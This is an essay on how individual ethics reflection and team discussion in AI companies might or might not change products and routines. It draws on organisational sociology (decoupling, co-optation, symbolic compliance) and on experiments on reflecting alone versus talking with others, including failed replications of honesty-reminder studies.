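# Individual reflection and team discussion as means of ethical change in technology organisations

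## How an ethics exercise is supposed to change an organisation

Many companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems ask their engineers, designers and data scientists to think about whom their work might harm. They usually do this as part of a responsible-AI programme, the policies, roles, reviews, tools and training meant to prevent harm from the company's AI systems. Some parts are technical, such as software that compares a model's error rates across groups of people. Others involve employees reflecting or talking, in the hope that the company will then behave differently.

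In individual reflection, a person thinks alone about the ethics of their work, using prompts, checklists, written statements or training. DrivenData's *An ethics checklist for data scientists* presents Deon, a small program that adds a list of ethics questions to a data scientist's project folder. Other tools are pledges. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (Green, 2021) describes how the group Data for Democracy worked with Bloomberg and another firm on a code for data scientists, with 20 principles such as "I will respect human dignity". A third kind relies on practice. The designers of an engineering toolkit in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* want engineers to repeat its exercises until ethical analysis becomes a habit.

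In team discussion, people who work together talk about the ethics of their work, with or without a facilitator. The design firm IDEO publishes a deck of AI ethics cards whose rules let any team member raise a "Pause flag" when a feature does not feel human-centred. Consequence Scanning, a British workshop format, fits into a team's ordinary development cycle. Google has run facilitated workshops for its own engineering teams. Individual reflection and team discussion can overlap, as in Microsoft's Harms Modeling exercise, which one person can do alone, though Microsoft recommends doing it as a group.

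### Theories of change

A theory of change states the steps by which someone expects an activity to produce a result, and the assumption behind each step. Evaluators of social programmes have used these accounts for more than 50 years, according to *Theories of Change in Reality* (Koleros, Adrien and Tyrrell, 2024). Carol Weiss, an American evaluation researcher, made an influential case for them in *Nothing as Practical as Good Theory* (1995). At the time, foundations were paying for ambitious neighbourhood anti-poverty schemes and had trouble telling whether, or why, any of them worked.

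Weiss's example is a job-training course for disadvantaged young people. The theory is that teaching them skills will lead to work, and Weiss divides it into fifteen steps. Young people must hear of the course, sign up, attend, learn the material and look for work. Someone must also provide good trainers, jobs with adequate pay must exist nearby, and employers must hire the trainees and treat them well enough that they stay. The trainees themselves carry out fewer than half of these steps. Weiss thinks this explains why the gains from such courses are usually small. Policymakers hailed one San Diego programme as a great success because, after two years, about 6 percent more of its participants than of a control group had jobs. Some of that difference later faded.

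Splitting the theory into steps also makes competing explanations easier to see. If young people lack work mainly because there are too few entry-level jobs, a better course will not help much. The sponsors may have considered and rejected that explanation, or they may never have thought of it. An evaluator who has written down the steps can at least look for the one that failed.

The method has since spread widely, and evaluators complain about how it is used. Patricia Rogers, writing a decade after a later piece by Weiss, found in *Theory-Based Evaluation* that the approach had become commonplace and was often used simplistically. B. Wong (2025) writes in *From thinking to ticking* that in English universities, where the regulator presses for evaluation, a theory of change can become "something to fill in, rather than to work with". Mary Tangelder called her chapter in the volume by Koleros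 and colleagues "How to ensure no-one uses your theory of change". Ethics checklists attract the same complaint. Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* that one team at a technology organisation they observed filled in its responsible-AI templates after the fact, solely to show clients that it had complied.

### Five steps, and where they break

Spelled out in Weiss's manner, the theory behind an ethics exercise has five steps.

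1. Noticing a problem. Someone sees that the work could harm or fail somebody. The assumption is that people miss such problems mainly because nobody directs their attention to them.
2. Speaking up. That person tells someone else. The assumption is that they expect a hearing and do not expect to pay for it.
3. A changed decision. Someone with authority over money, dates or design chooses differently. The assumption is that the concern reaches this person and outweighs the other things they answer for.
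4. A changed product. What people use is now different. The assumption is that the team has the time, skill and data to carry out the decision, and that the remedy works.
5. A changed routine. The organisation handles the next case differently, whoever happens to be on the project. The assumption is that somebody writes the change into a process and keeps paying for it.

In an invented case, a company sells pharmacies a telephone line that takes repeat-prescription orders by voice. An engineer working through a checklist before launch reaches a question about whether the training data resemble the future users. She looks at the recordings and finds that nearly all the speakers are call-centre staff and students. Hardly anyone is over 70, although older people will place most of the orders. If everything goes well, she tells her team about the gap, the product manager postpones the launch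 to buy more recordings, the retrained system understands older callers, and the company starts checking speakers' ages in every new set of recordings.

Her doubt can easily fail to reach anyone else. She may suppose that someone has already tested the system on older callers, or she may type "age coverage limited" into the checklist file, which nobody else opens. She may also understand the problem but keep quiet because the launch is nine days away. In each case the checklist has made her reflect, as its designers intended. If she controls the relevant decision, though, she can change the product without asking anyone, for example when she chooses the recordings for the training set and has others to choose from.

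Suppose she does raise it, and all six members of the team agree with her. They may still lack the budget for new recordings, and the sales department may have promised the pharmacies a date, so they write "revisit after launch" in the minutes. Or the product manager may agree to buy recordings, but they arrive too late. Or the team may fix this product, but then the engineer changes jobs and the next team buys the same cheap recordings from the same supplier. In each case the company can truthfully report that it held an ethics discussion, although its practice has not changed. Sociologists call this gap decoupling.

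In practice, the later steps depend heavily on a person's position. In *Beyond the principle-practice gap* (2026), a study of people who do responsible-AI work, one participant could refuse to share case data because their unit was "attached to the protection part" of the organisation. A colleague elsewhere might have been challenged for the same refusal. Another participant attributed their team's fieldwork and repeated revisions to the "luxury of time" at a research institute. Whether a decision outlived its project depended on relationships between organisations. One participant's tools were discontinued, while another's went on to further use.

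### What the toolkits leave out

The designers of ethics exercises rarely write down the steps by which an exercise is supposed to change an organisation. The most direct evidence comes from *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (Richmond Wong, Madaio and Merrill, 2022), a study of AI ethics toolkits, which are packages of software, worksheets, cards or instructions for dealing with ethical problems. In mid-2021 the researchers searched earlier research and ran Google searches that a practitioner might run. They found 57 candidates and kept 27 for close reading. Technology companies were involved in producing 16 of the 27. The researchers then sorted the toolkits' content on values, users, the work required and the organisation where people would do that work.

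They concluded that the toolkits mostly present ethics as technical work for individual practitioners, and that any reflection or discussion they include comes "without a theory of change" for the organisation. That is a little too strong, because the same paper describes theories of change that the toolkits imply. In one, an individual becomes aware of a problem and redirects the design. In another, a team's decisions improve because its members talk. A few toolkits rely on pressure from communities or the press. The first two theories leave out the steps between a person's awareness or a team's agreement and a change in the product.

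The clearest gap in the toolkits is how they deal with power. One toolkit for governments recommends "power-aware" engagement with the community but offers no method for it. Several encourage every team member to speak, yet only one of the 27, Design Ethically, supplied resources for workplace organising, which might give staff some leverage if nobody listens. The toolkits also offer little help with persuading others. Deon's documentation is written for "good-faith actors", and an IDEO card includes the reassurance that "there is a good chance someone else is having similar thoughts". The engineer in the pharmacy case needs help most when nobody else shares their concerns, and dissent may be hard in a team that is busy reaching agreement. Wong, Madaio and Merrill would like toolkits to help people make the case to their leadership, find out who makes which decisions, and act together. They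 also see a risk in presenting ethics as good business, since the business reasons may end up deciding which ethical concerns count.

They chose the 27 toolkits for variety, so the counts do not describe toolkits in general. They also read the documents without watching anyone use them. A good facilitator might supply everything the instructions omit, but a company that downloads a toolkit does not get a facilitator with it.

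Hollanek (2024), in *The Ethico-Politics of Design Toolkits*, draws on existing reviews to argue that most toolkits reduce ethics to something an engineer can complete by ticking boxes, and that this limits how much change they can bring about. On this view even the first step in the chain is in doubt, because the exercise has already determined what can count as a problem. The pharmacy engineer's checklist led her to the missing voices, but it would probably not have led her to ask whether people who struggle with telephones should lose the counter assistant. *Beyond the principle-practice gap* distinguishes reflection within a professional framework from reflection on the framework itself, and her checklist prompts the first kind. Hollanek does not want to abandon toolkits, but he points to alternatives that draw on feminist theory and critical design, and advises people to use the format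 without overselling it.

Green makes a broader criticism in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics*, writing that the focus on engineers' design choices depends on a "narrow theory of change". Engineers typically have little power over corporate strategy. Executives can keep them from learning the full scope of a project, and those who find out and protest often resign or lose their jobs while the company carries on. He argues that the notable improvements came from activists, tech workers, journalists and scholars acting collectively. He also warns of what sociologists call co-optation, in which a company adopts its critics' language without changing course.

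An earlier essay, *Data Science as Political Action* (Green, 2018), discusses why small improvements might fail to add up. It compares data scientists' reforms to a greedy algorithm, which always takes whichever next move looks best. A walker in fog who only steps uphill will reach the top of the nearest hill and stay there, even if a mountain stands across the valley. In the same way, a reform that makes a bad system run a little better can entrench it. Green's example is software that predicts which defendants will miss their trial or be rearrested. The software may make decisions about pretrial detention more consistent, but it may also make the practice harder to end.

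Green aimed that argument at projects that apply data science to social problems, and it transfers imperfectly to a workshop inside a company. Buying recordings of older speakers, for example, does not obviously entrench anything. His alternative, building solidarity among workers, also needs an explanation of how it would lead to a changed product. But he is right that good intentions in many separate places do not add up to a change of direction unless something combines them.

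### The case for starting with noticing

Toolkit designers reasonably answer that nobody can raise, decide or fix what nobody has seen. DrivenData's documentation for Deon, as quoted in Boing Boing's *Customizable ethics checklists for Big Data researchers* (2018), describes the conversation that the checklist should provoke as part of a larger organisational commitment, and gives the main benefit as not overlooking important work. DrivenData never claimed that a checklist would reform a company. O'Reilly's *Don't let your ethical judgement go to sleep* explains why people overlook things: an unethical project often results from a series of small decisions, none of them terrible, during which ethics fades into the background. Even Green's path towards a politically engaged data science begins with becoming interested and then reflecting.

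There is recent evidence that practitioners often overlook the harms their systems might cause. Nahar and colleagues spent about 22 hours observing meetings and working sessions at their partner organisation, which had templates, workflows and training in place. Most data scientists there thought that responsible AI had little to do with their work, and one skipped the fairness section of a design template to get to the part she needed. The researchers then ran a study with 29 practitioners, some of whom read short, surprising stories about harms that their own kind of system might cause. They spent ten times longer identifying harms than those who read ordinary stories, and named five times as many new categories of harm. A better exercise can therefore help people notice many more harms, but the experiment did not test whether they would raise them with a manager.

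Supporters of these exercises concede that discussion is not enough. According to O'Reilly's *Of oaths and checklists*, discussion had made people aware, and the next task was to connect it to practice. The article on sleeping judgement also lists reasons why decent people go along with bad projects. Several of these would hold back even someone who had noticed the problem, such as wanting to avoid a confrontation with management or depending on their employer for their career.

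How much an exercise that improves noticing can change an organisation depends on whether noticing is the weakest step. As an invented example, suppose engineers notice 70% of problems, and each of the four later steps follows the one before it 70% of the time. Then about 17 problems in 100 lead to a changed routine, and an exercise that made noticing perfect would raise that only to 24. If engineers notice just 10% of problems and the later steps stay the same, only about 2 in 100 lead to a changed routine, and an exercise that raised noticing to 70% would multiply that by seven. Nahar and colleagues' organisation looks more like the second case.

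The calculation assumes that people who notice a problem only when prompted will speak up as often as people who notice one unprompted. This may be too optimistic, since one developer in the same organisation told the researchers that she would use the assessment templates only if the company made her.

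## What organisational sociology predicts

Sociologists of organisations have doubted for decades that a company's decisions follow, even loosely, from what its staff know and agree on, which is the assumption behind ethics exercises. Some study how organisations adopt a new idea and carry on as before, while others study how people without much formal power sometimes change their workplace. Hardly any of them had ethics workshops in mind, so applying their theories to workshops takes some extrapolation.

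### Policies that do not reach the work

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations adopt many of their departments, rules and procedures because the outside world expects them. No Smoking signs protect a company against a charge of negligence whether or not anyone enforces them, and an economic forecast can reassure investors even if nobody reads it. The usual explanation had been that such structures coordinate work efficiently, but researchers who watched organisations closely kept finding that people broke the rules and left decisions unimplemented.

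Expected structures often get in the way of the work. A general rule may not suit a particular patient or school class, and rules from different sources may contradict each other. Close inspection would only document these conflicts, so organisations tend to let their work differ from the expected structure, which is what decoupling originally meant. Managers delegate to professionals, keep goals vague and avoid data on results. In Meyer and Rowan's examples, hospitals try to ignore their cure rates and schools play down measures of achievement. Staff assume that their colleagues are doing their jobs properly, and outsiders such as accrediting agencies mostly accept credentials at face value. Meyer and Rowan call this the logic of confidence.

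If this theory is right, companies will take up ethics workshops when customers, regulators and peers come to expect them. The workshops will be much alike across companies, but what happens afterwards will vary. A company will know how many teams attended but have little idea how many products changed, and it will show little interest in finding out. If a company checked six months later what had become of each concern raised, that would be evidence against the theory.

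Meyer and Rowan wrote that the confidence such ceremonies generate is "in no way fraudulent", and that committed staff often make things work informally backstage. Engineers can sincerely value a workshop that has no effect on their product, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence of whether the workshop changes it.

The theory also applies more strongly to some kinds of work than others. Customers and governments can inspect a car, but it is much harder to discredit a high-school graduate. By the same reasoning, a problem should stay tied to the work if it appears in a number the customer checks, such as the share of older callers whose orders fail in the invented pharmacy case. A vaguer worry about whether the telephone line treats callers with respect would probably lose that connection.

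The 1977 article proposed tests of its argument but did not run them. Later studies found more variety than it suggests. *Faking It or Muddling Through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) drew on 359 interviews in and around 17 multinational corporations and found that firms under identical pressure decoupled policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where firms left the response to local units without coordinating it, some gaps between policy and practice were intentional and others emerged without being planned. An unused ethics policy is therefore poor evidence that executives never intended to apply it.

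### Practices that do not reach the goal

Staff sometimes follow a policy faithfully, yet nobody can tell whether it serves its purpose. Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell, in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), call this a gap between means and ends, and think it is now the more common and more consequential kind of decoupling. They expect an organisation with this gap to keep adding internal structure, keep reforming itself, and often divert resources from its core goals.

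In *Decoupling revisited*, Bromley, Hwang and Powell (2012) also looked for the pattern in a random sample of 200 nonprofit organisations around San Francisco. They interviewed the organisations' leaders about strategic plans, among other topics, and 80 described their plans in enough detail to classify. Of these, 24 had plans that sat unused, while 49 had made planning a regular part of their work. Yet the leaders of the 49 could not say for certain that planning helped them achieve their mission.

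About nine in ten leaders in each group cited the need to satisfy funders or solve some immediate problem, so these reasons did not distinguish the groups. Participation differed somewhat. People beyond the director and the board took part in 44 of the 49 organisations where planning became routine, and in 16 of the 24 where it did not. Leaders who saw planning as an ordinary management tool were also more common in the first group (11 of 49, against 1 of 24). These associations are based on what directors told interviewers. Bromley and colleagues did not measure whether any plan worked, so the 49 may include some real successes, but the benefit of their planning is unknown.

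Given this finding, involving the whole team should help an ethics workshop become established. But a company could hire people to run the workshop, redesign it every year and take engineers away from testing to attend it without making a less harmful product. In terms of the five steps, it would have changed its routine without the product change that was supposed to come first. AI ethics looks especially exposed to this problem because, as *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) points out, its outcomes are hard to measure.

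*How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (Athanasopoulou, Marti and colleagues, 2024) compares the social-responsibility work of two mining companies, a water utility and a tobacco company, using 81 interviews and 70 documents. All four reported similar outside pressure, but only one mining company and the water utility mostly achieved what their projects intended. Those two gathered knowledge about what was happening in each place and changed their practices to fit it, while the other two concentrated on making practice consistent across the company. All four companies are old and very large, and the researchers judged success largely from what managers and the intended beneficiaries said. Still, the finding counts against the usual corporate tendency to roll out one standard workshop for every product. An approach that varies from place to place is, however, harder for regulators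 and other outsiders to check.

### Sharing responsibility without sharing power

Philip Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) established co-optation as a concept in sociology. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal corporation founded in 1933 to build dams, generate electricity and develop a poor region, promised to govern through local institutions. Selznick studied how this worked in practice and found two quite different arrangements.

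Voluntary associations of farmers helped to administer the Authority's programmes and gave them local legitimacy, but had little say over what the programmes were. Selznick called this formal co-optation, in which an organisation shares the burdens and public appearance of power but keeps the power itself. The agricultural colleges and their allies in the Farm Bureau, a lobby dominated by better-off farmers, could do the Authority political damage. They gained lasting influence over its agricultural policy, which Selznick called informal co-optation, and the Authority ended up at odds with another federal agency that served poorer farmers. *Power Relations across Organizations and Fields* (2021) credits the book with inspiring scholars to study organisations as sites of political struggle.

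Critics of technology companies, Green among them, usually mean something close to formal co-optation. The Authority did change course, though, in favour of the people who could threaten it. Selznick's theory therefore predicts that a workshop will give staff a share of the responsibility for a product but no say over its launch, and that substantial concessions will go to those with leverage. After the workshop, the manager can answer a late objection by pointing out that everyone had a chance to speak. The company will postpone the launch if the pharmacy chain threatens to cancel its contract, but will only invite the pharmacy engineer to the workshop. This prediction would be wrong for any company where ordinary engineers are scarce enough to have leverage.

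### Visible structures that come to define compliance

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed discrimination by employers in the United States without clearly defining it, so employers had to work out what it meant and how to measure compliance, according to Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law*. Lauren Edelman studied their response in *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), using survey data from 346 organisations. Employers created equal-opportunity offices and written rules, which showed attention to the law but left managers much of their discretion. She argued that such laws invite this response because they are ambiguous, regulate procedure more than results, and are weakly enforced.

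This is symbolic compliance, and it goes a step beyond what Meyer and Rowan described. In Edelman's account, people gradually come to understand compliance as having the visible structures. She and her colleagues later traced how organisations subject to the law helped shape the law's meaning, as American judges came to treat an employer's grievance procedure or anti-discrimination policy as evidence of fair treatment, sometimes without asking how well it worked.

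The legal scholar Ari Waldman made the same argument about data protection in *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020). Companies appoint privacy officers, write policies, train staff and fill in impact assessments, and Waldman fears that regulators and courts will accept the paperwork as a substitute for protecting data.

Ethics workshops would be an obvious next case for Edelman's theory wherever a law asks for "appropriate" attention to the risks of AI without defining it, because a workshop is cheap and produces minutes. The theory suggests that these records would become more polished as the legal stakes rose. A sentence such as "we know this fails for people over 70" helps engineers but could be used against the company in court, so its lawyers would probably revise the template to discourage such admissions. It would also fit the theory if companies started to hold their frankest discussions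 off the record, although that might improve the discussions.

### Pushing from inside

Even when a company creates an office for show, some of the people who work there will take the job seriously. Debra Meyerson and Maureen Scully described such people in *Tempered Radicalism and the Politics of Ambivalence and Change* (1995). A tempered radical is committed both to an organisation and to a cause at odds with its culture, as a feminist manager might be in a firm run by and for men. Meyerson and Scully thought that these people could make progress through small wins, limited changes that reveal where the resistance lies and who might help. They also warned that colleagues on both sides may suspect a tempered radical of hypocrisy. Tempered radicals may be tempted to postpone every fight until they are more senior, and by then they may no longer want to fight.

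A workshop could matter to tempered radicals in a way its designers did not intend, by showing them who else is worried. Green's objection to piecemeal reform also applies to small wins. Meyerson and Scully would presumably answer that insiders learn what larger changes are possible by trying for smaller ones. Their article describes tempered radicals persuasively but does not show how often they succeed.

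Paul DiMaggio proposed in 1988 that new institutions arise when "organized actors with sufficient resources" see in them a chance to pursue interests they value highly. Researchers call these actors institutional entrepreneurs. *How Actors Change Institutions* (2009), a review of two decades of research by Julie Battilana, Bernard Leca and Eva Boxenbaum, describes the entrepreneurs' task as framing a problem, proposing a remedy and gathering allies and resources behind it. An ethics exercise helps with the framing, but it usually supplies no resources, and it supplies allies only if others take part.

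The kind of ally also matters. In *Change Agents, Networks, and Institutions* (2012), Battilana and Tiziana Casciaro followed 68 attempts at change in Britain's National Health Service. Changes that broke sharply with existing practice did better when the person promoting them had contacts who did not know one another, while modest changes did better when those contacts were close-knit. Discussion within a single team should therefore be enough for a modest change such as buying more varied recordings, but cancelling a product would need allies in sales, law and senior management who do not normally talk to each other.

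*Selling Issues to Top Management* (1993), by Jane Dutton and Susan Ashford, is about how middle managers compete for executives' limited attention. Dutton and Ashford proposed that success depends on how managers present an issue, whom they involve and which channels they use, and that managers weigh the damage that failure would do to their own standing. For workshops, this implies that a concern with several names attached, raised while the budget is still open, has better prospects than one engineer's doubt nine days before launch. But presenting an issue well to executives often means presenting it as a business risk, which carries the danger that Wong, Madaio and Merrill saw in the business case for ethics.

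### Speaking up and leaving

All of these routes depend on somebody speaking. Amy Edmondson's *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999) is the standard study of what makes that easier. She studied 51 teams at a manufacturing company through interviews, observation and questionnaires. To measure psychological safety, she had members rate seven statements about their team, such as whether it often held mistakes against people. Managers who received a team's work, but did not belong to it, rated its performance. Teams with more psychological safety asked for feedback, discussed errors and sought outside information more often. Edmondson called this learning behaviour, and it accounted for the link between safety and performance. Members' confidence that their team could do its job did not predict learning once she had taken safety into account. Supportive conditions and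 good coaching by the team leader went with greater safety.

The study took place in one company and measured associations, so it cannot rule out that success makes teams more relaxed. A more serious limit for ethics is that admitting a mistake on a production line helps the team reach its target, while saying that the product should not launch threatens it, so a team that tolerates mistakes may be much less tolerant of such objections. Psychological safety is also a property of the team, and the power to change a decision often lies outside it, so Edmondson's work bears mainly on whether people speak up. Her earlier study of eight hospital units found more recorded medication errors in the better-led units, apparently because nurses there were more willing to report them. A rise in ethical concerns after a workshop may likewise mean that staff have become more willing to raise them.

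In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman examined the choice between complaining ("voice") and leaving ("exit"), which remains open to people whose complaints have no effect. He started from the Nigerian railways, which performed badly for years although lorries competed with them for freight. Hirschman argued that competition had not forced the railways to improve because the customers most likely to complain had switched to lorries and the state covered the lost revenue. Loyalty can hold people back long enough to complain, and a credible threat to leave makes a complaint more forceful.

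A technology company that depends on scarce engineers is likely to be hurt more by losing them than the railways were by losing a shipper. The other half of the argument still applies. If a workshop convinces the two most troubled members of a team that nothing will change, and they resign, a survey of the remaining members will find less concern than before. Because of this selection effect, a failed workshop could produce reassuring survey results.

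Hirschman also drew on an insider's account of American policy in Vietnam to describe what can happen to those who stay. Officials who doubted the war acquired a recognised role as in-house dissenters, so everyone knew in advance what they would say and could discount it. An ethics specialist who asks the ethical question at every meeting runs the same risk, which is one argument for having different people ask it.

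### Reflection as a property of the team

Innocenti (2025) argues in *Reflexivity and AI start-ups* that nobody in a young AI company has the time or the overview to think through the consequences of the whole product. He proposes that the team can be reflective even if no member is, in the way that a honeybee colony can choose a good nest site although no bee compares all the sites. A scout bee advertises a site by dancing. Other bees inspect it for themselves and dance for it only if they too judge it good.

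The human version draws on the moral philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who thought moral reflection arises from conflicts between a person's roles. A developer notices that the most efficient way to do a task clashes with a responsibility from elsewhere in life, for instance as the child of an elderly parent, and tells a colleague. The colleague examines the worry from another set of responsibilities, and either lets it drop, suggests a technical fix or passes it on. Most of this would happen during ordinary work rather than through a solitary checklist or a scheduled workshop. The habit of leaving the rest of one's life outside the office prevents it.

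Innocenti discusses an objection from the philosopher Kendy Hess, which involves an imaginary company called ACME. Every member is committed to protecting the environment, yet a series of individually reasonable decisions produces a factory line that pollutes a river. Innocenti replies that the discharge was not part of anyone's daily tasks. This seems right, but it implies that somebody with authority must make such a problem part of a person's job before that person's conscience can help, and an understaffed start-up will have many problems that are nobody's job. The model also assumes that colleagues are like-minded enough to take up one another's worries. Innocenti offers no data and accepts that collective reflection "does not suffice" for an ethically better technology. His argument covers noticing and speaking up, and it makes a fair case that a start-up should create ways to pass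 on concerns before it trains individuals.

### When empty policies start to bind

Decoupling need not last. Tim Hallett's *The Myth Incarnate* (2010) is an ethnography of an American primary school, the kind of organisation from which Meyer and Rowan drew many examples. Accountability had been official policy there for some time, but teachers still ran their classrooms as they liked. A new principal set out to enforce the policy, monitoring classrooms and tightening procedures until practice matched it. Hallett calls this process recoupling. In the turmoil that followed, teachers lost their sense of what good work consisted of, and many turned against her.

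So someone with authority can turn a dormant ethics policy into a real constraint without first having to get a policy adopted. The case gives no evidence that recoupling happens by itself or that it improves matters. Engineers might also see an ethics review that a new executive suddenly enforces as an attack on their competence.

Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen make a more hopeful argument in *CSR as Aspirational Talk* (2013). Critics call a company hypocritical when it announces ideals that it does not yet meet. The three scholars reply that the announcement can itself change the company, because it gives employees and outsiders a standard to quote. If critics punished every gap between talk and action, companies would promise only what they already did. The argument is conceptual, and it works only if someone quotes the standard. A public AI principle gives the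 pharmacy engineer a sentence to quote to her manager. If she loses a promotion for quoting it, the sentence will not be used much, though the company will still get credit for writing it.

### Conditions to test

The theories differ on how often exercises lead to change, but they suggest fairly similar ways to study the question. Researchers could compare exercises that differ in the following respects.

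- Authority to decide: whether someone in the discussion can delay, fund or stop the work. Selznick's account implies that little else matters without this.
- Space away from superiors: whether staff can talk where their managers cannot hear them, a condition that Katherine Kellogg's hospital study made prominent. It pulls against the previous condition, so a company may need two kinds of meeting.
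- Allies across ranks and departments, especially for changes that break sharply with current practice.
- Outside pressure from customers, regulators or the press. This gives staff leverage and also rewards paperwork, so the test should measure changes to products separately from new policies.
- A tie to routine work, meaning that a concern enters the same schedule and budget as any other defect. Attendance at regular workshops would not count.
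- A later check on results, with freedom to alter the exercise in response.

Comparisons of diversity programmes across many firms come closest to a large-scale test of such conditions. Experiments can isolate the earlier steps, starting with whether people notice and say more alone or in a group.

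## Experiments on reflecting alone and talking with others

A company that offers an ethics workshop to volunteers will probably find that those who came care more about ethics than the rest of its staff, but they may have cared more before the workshop. An experiment avoids this selection effect by choosing at random who takes part. Researchers have rarely run one on responsible-AI practice. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) counted two controlled experiments among 161 empirical studies of practitioners. Most of the evidence comes from other groups and tasks, such as students reporting puzzle scores and wartime volunteers deciding what to cook.

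### Three minutes, or one email

The best-known comparison of thinking alone with talking to someone is *Contemplation and Conversation* (2012), by Brian Gunia, Long Wang, Li Huang, Jiunwen Wang and Keith Murnighan. Participants could tell another participant the truth and earn less, or lie and try to earn more. According to an article Trang (2011) wrote for the researchers' business school, some participants had to choose immediately and some had to think for three minutes. Others exchanged an email with an anonymous stranger who seemed to face the same choice, and who planned either to be honest or to act in their own interest.

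Of the people who had thought for three minutes or heard from the honest stranger, 84% told the truth, compared with 53% of those who had chosen immediately or heard from the selfish one. Trang reports this as odds 4.5 times higher, which sounds more dramatic than an extra three people in ten, though that is still a large difference for one email.

Depending on what the other person said, a conversation either helped about as much as reflection or did not help. The researchers told SmartBrief, a business news service, that people facing choices between right and wrong are undecided and easily swayed. If that is correct, the first confident speaker in a workshop may matter more than the questions on the cards. The experiment cannot show whether this is true, because its "conversation" was a single exchange with a partner whose position the researchers had set in advance.

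Feri, Giannetti and Guarnieri (2022), in *Risk-taking for others*, let people actually talk to each other. In 2017 they asked 412 students at the University of Pisa to choose between two gambles that also affected a stranger in another room. The fair gamble paid the chooser 6 euros for certain and gave the stranger a five-in-six chance of 6 euros. The unfair one paid the chooser the same 6 euros plus a one-in-six chance of another 10, but cut the stranger's chance to one in six. On average, the unfair choice gained the chooser about 1.70 euros and cost the stranger 4.

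Everyone had four minutes to read the instructions. Some participants then chose straight away, while others first spent four more minutes thinking in silence. The rest spent those four minutes talking, in person or by chat, with one or two people who faced the same choice, and then chose privately. Of those who chose straight away, 50% picked the unfair gamble, compared with 36% of those who reflected and 26% of those who talked. Only the gap between talking and choosing straight away was statistically clear. Neither the size of the discussion group nor the use of chat made a clear difference.

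The researchers therefore ran more sessions in 2022, with 112 new students who either reflected or chatted. With both rounds combined, 49% of reflectors chose unfairly, almost the same as the 50% among students who had chosen straight away, while the figure for talkers stayed at 26%. If the combined figure is a simple average, about two-thirds of the reflectors in 2022 must have chosen unfairly, compared with just over a third in 2017. A difference that large suggests that four minutes of silent reflection have no reliable effect. This also fits a 2018 experiment by Andersen and colleagues, in which people who could sleep on a decision gave no more money away and cheated no less than people who decided at once.

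The comparison is less fair to reflection than it looks, because Feri and colleagues told the talkers to discuss the consequences of the choice for both players but told the reflectors only to think. An ethics checklist, by contrast, gives people something specific to think about. The researchers propose repeating the experiment with a prompt of that kind. Until someone does, it remains unclear how much of the difference came from talking with another person and how much from the assigned topic.

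They also asked everyone how many people in the other room would choose unfairly. Reflectors guessed 55%, and talkers 44%. In their statistical analysis, this expectation accounted for nearly all the advantage of talking over reflecting, so the conversation may have worked mainly by convincing people that others would behave well. Participants gave their estimates after choosing, though, so some may have adjusted them to fit their own choice.

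If talk works by revealing what others consider normal, it should also be able to make people behave worse. *I Lie? We Lie! Why?* (2018), by Martin Kocher, Simeon Schudy and Lisa Spantig, reports this effect. Participants reported the outcome of a die roll for money, and those who could chat in a group first lied more than those who reported alone, even when one member's lie did not enrich the others. In the chats, people offered more arguments for lying than for honesty. The results may differ from those in Pisa because lying about the die cost only the experimenters, whereas the unfair gamble hurt another student, and because nobody had asked the liars to discuss consequences. A product team talking about a customer it has met is closer to the Pisa case, while a team talking about a reporting requirement it finds silly is closer to the die experiment.

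### Reminders, pledges and codes

Many ethics exercises assume that people already hold decent principles and need only be reminded of them at the right moment. The most famous support for this idea comes from *The Dishonesty of Honest People* (2008), by Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely. They theorised that people cheat only as much as they can while still thinking of themselves as honest, so thinking about honesty should reduce cheating. They asked 229 people to write down either the Ten Commandments or ten books they had read at school, and then to solve number puzzles. Some participants reported their own scores, with money at stake, and no one could check them.

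People who had listed books claimed to have solved 4.22 puzzles on average. Those who had listed commandments claimed 2.77, close to the roughly 3.1 that people solved when they could not cheat, so listing commandments seemed to have eliminated cheating. The effect size, which is the difference divided by the spread of scores, was 0.48, or moderate.

Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues (2018), in *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)*, repeated the experiment in 25 laboratories, using a procedure that the original researchers had approved. The main analysis covered 19 of the laboratories and 4,674 students, about twenty times the original number. Recalling the commandments had practically no effect. Students who had done so claimed 0.11 more puzzles than the others, and the margin of error allows for a reduction of at most 0.09, compared with 1.45 in the original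 experiment.

Another well-known finding has been retracted. In 2012 Lisa Shu and four colleagues, including Mazar and Ariely, reported that people who signed an honesty statement at the top of a form gave more truthful answers than people who signed at the bottom. One of their experiments used mileage reports from a car insurer's customers. The team published failed replications in 2020. In 2021 Data Colada, a blog that checks behavioural research, showed that someone had apparently fabricated the mileage data, and the journal retracted the paper. In 2023 *Psychological Science* retracted two papers by another member of the team, one on dishonesty and creativity and one on authenticity. Some advice on ethics training still cites the signature result.

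Drawing on this line of work, Bruton, Brown and colleagues (2019), in *Testing an active intervention to deter researchers' use of questionable research practices*, randomly assigned 201 researchers to one of two writing tasks of three to five minutes. Half wrote about how they modelled integrity in their own work and how this fitted their core ethical standards. The other half wrote about why fabrication, falsification and plagiarism are wrong. Everyone then rated 15 dubious but common practices, such as changing a study's design to please a funder, on a scale from 1 to 7.

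Writing about one's own integrity made no significant difference. Researchers who did so were slightly more accepting of the practices, rating their defensibility 3.01, against 2.94 in the other group, and their own willingness to engage in them 2.83, against 2.63. Bruton and colleagues suspect that describing oneself as ethical makes it easier to excuse what one does next, which their data suggest but do not establish. Since both groups wrote about ethics, the study also does not show whether either task is better than writing nothing. The result still casts some doubt on ethics statements that invite a team to explain how its product reflects the company's values.

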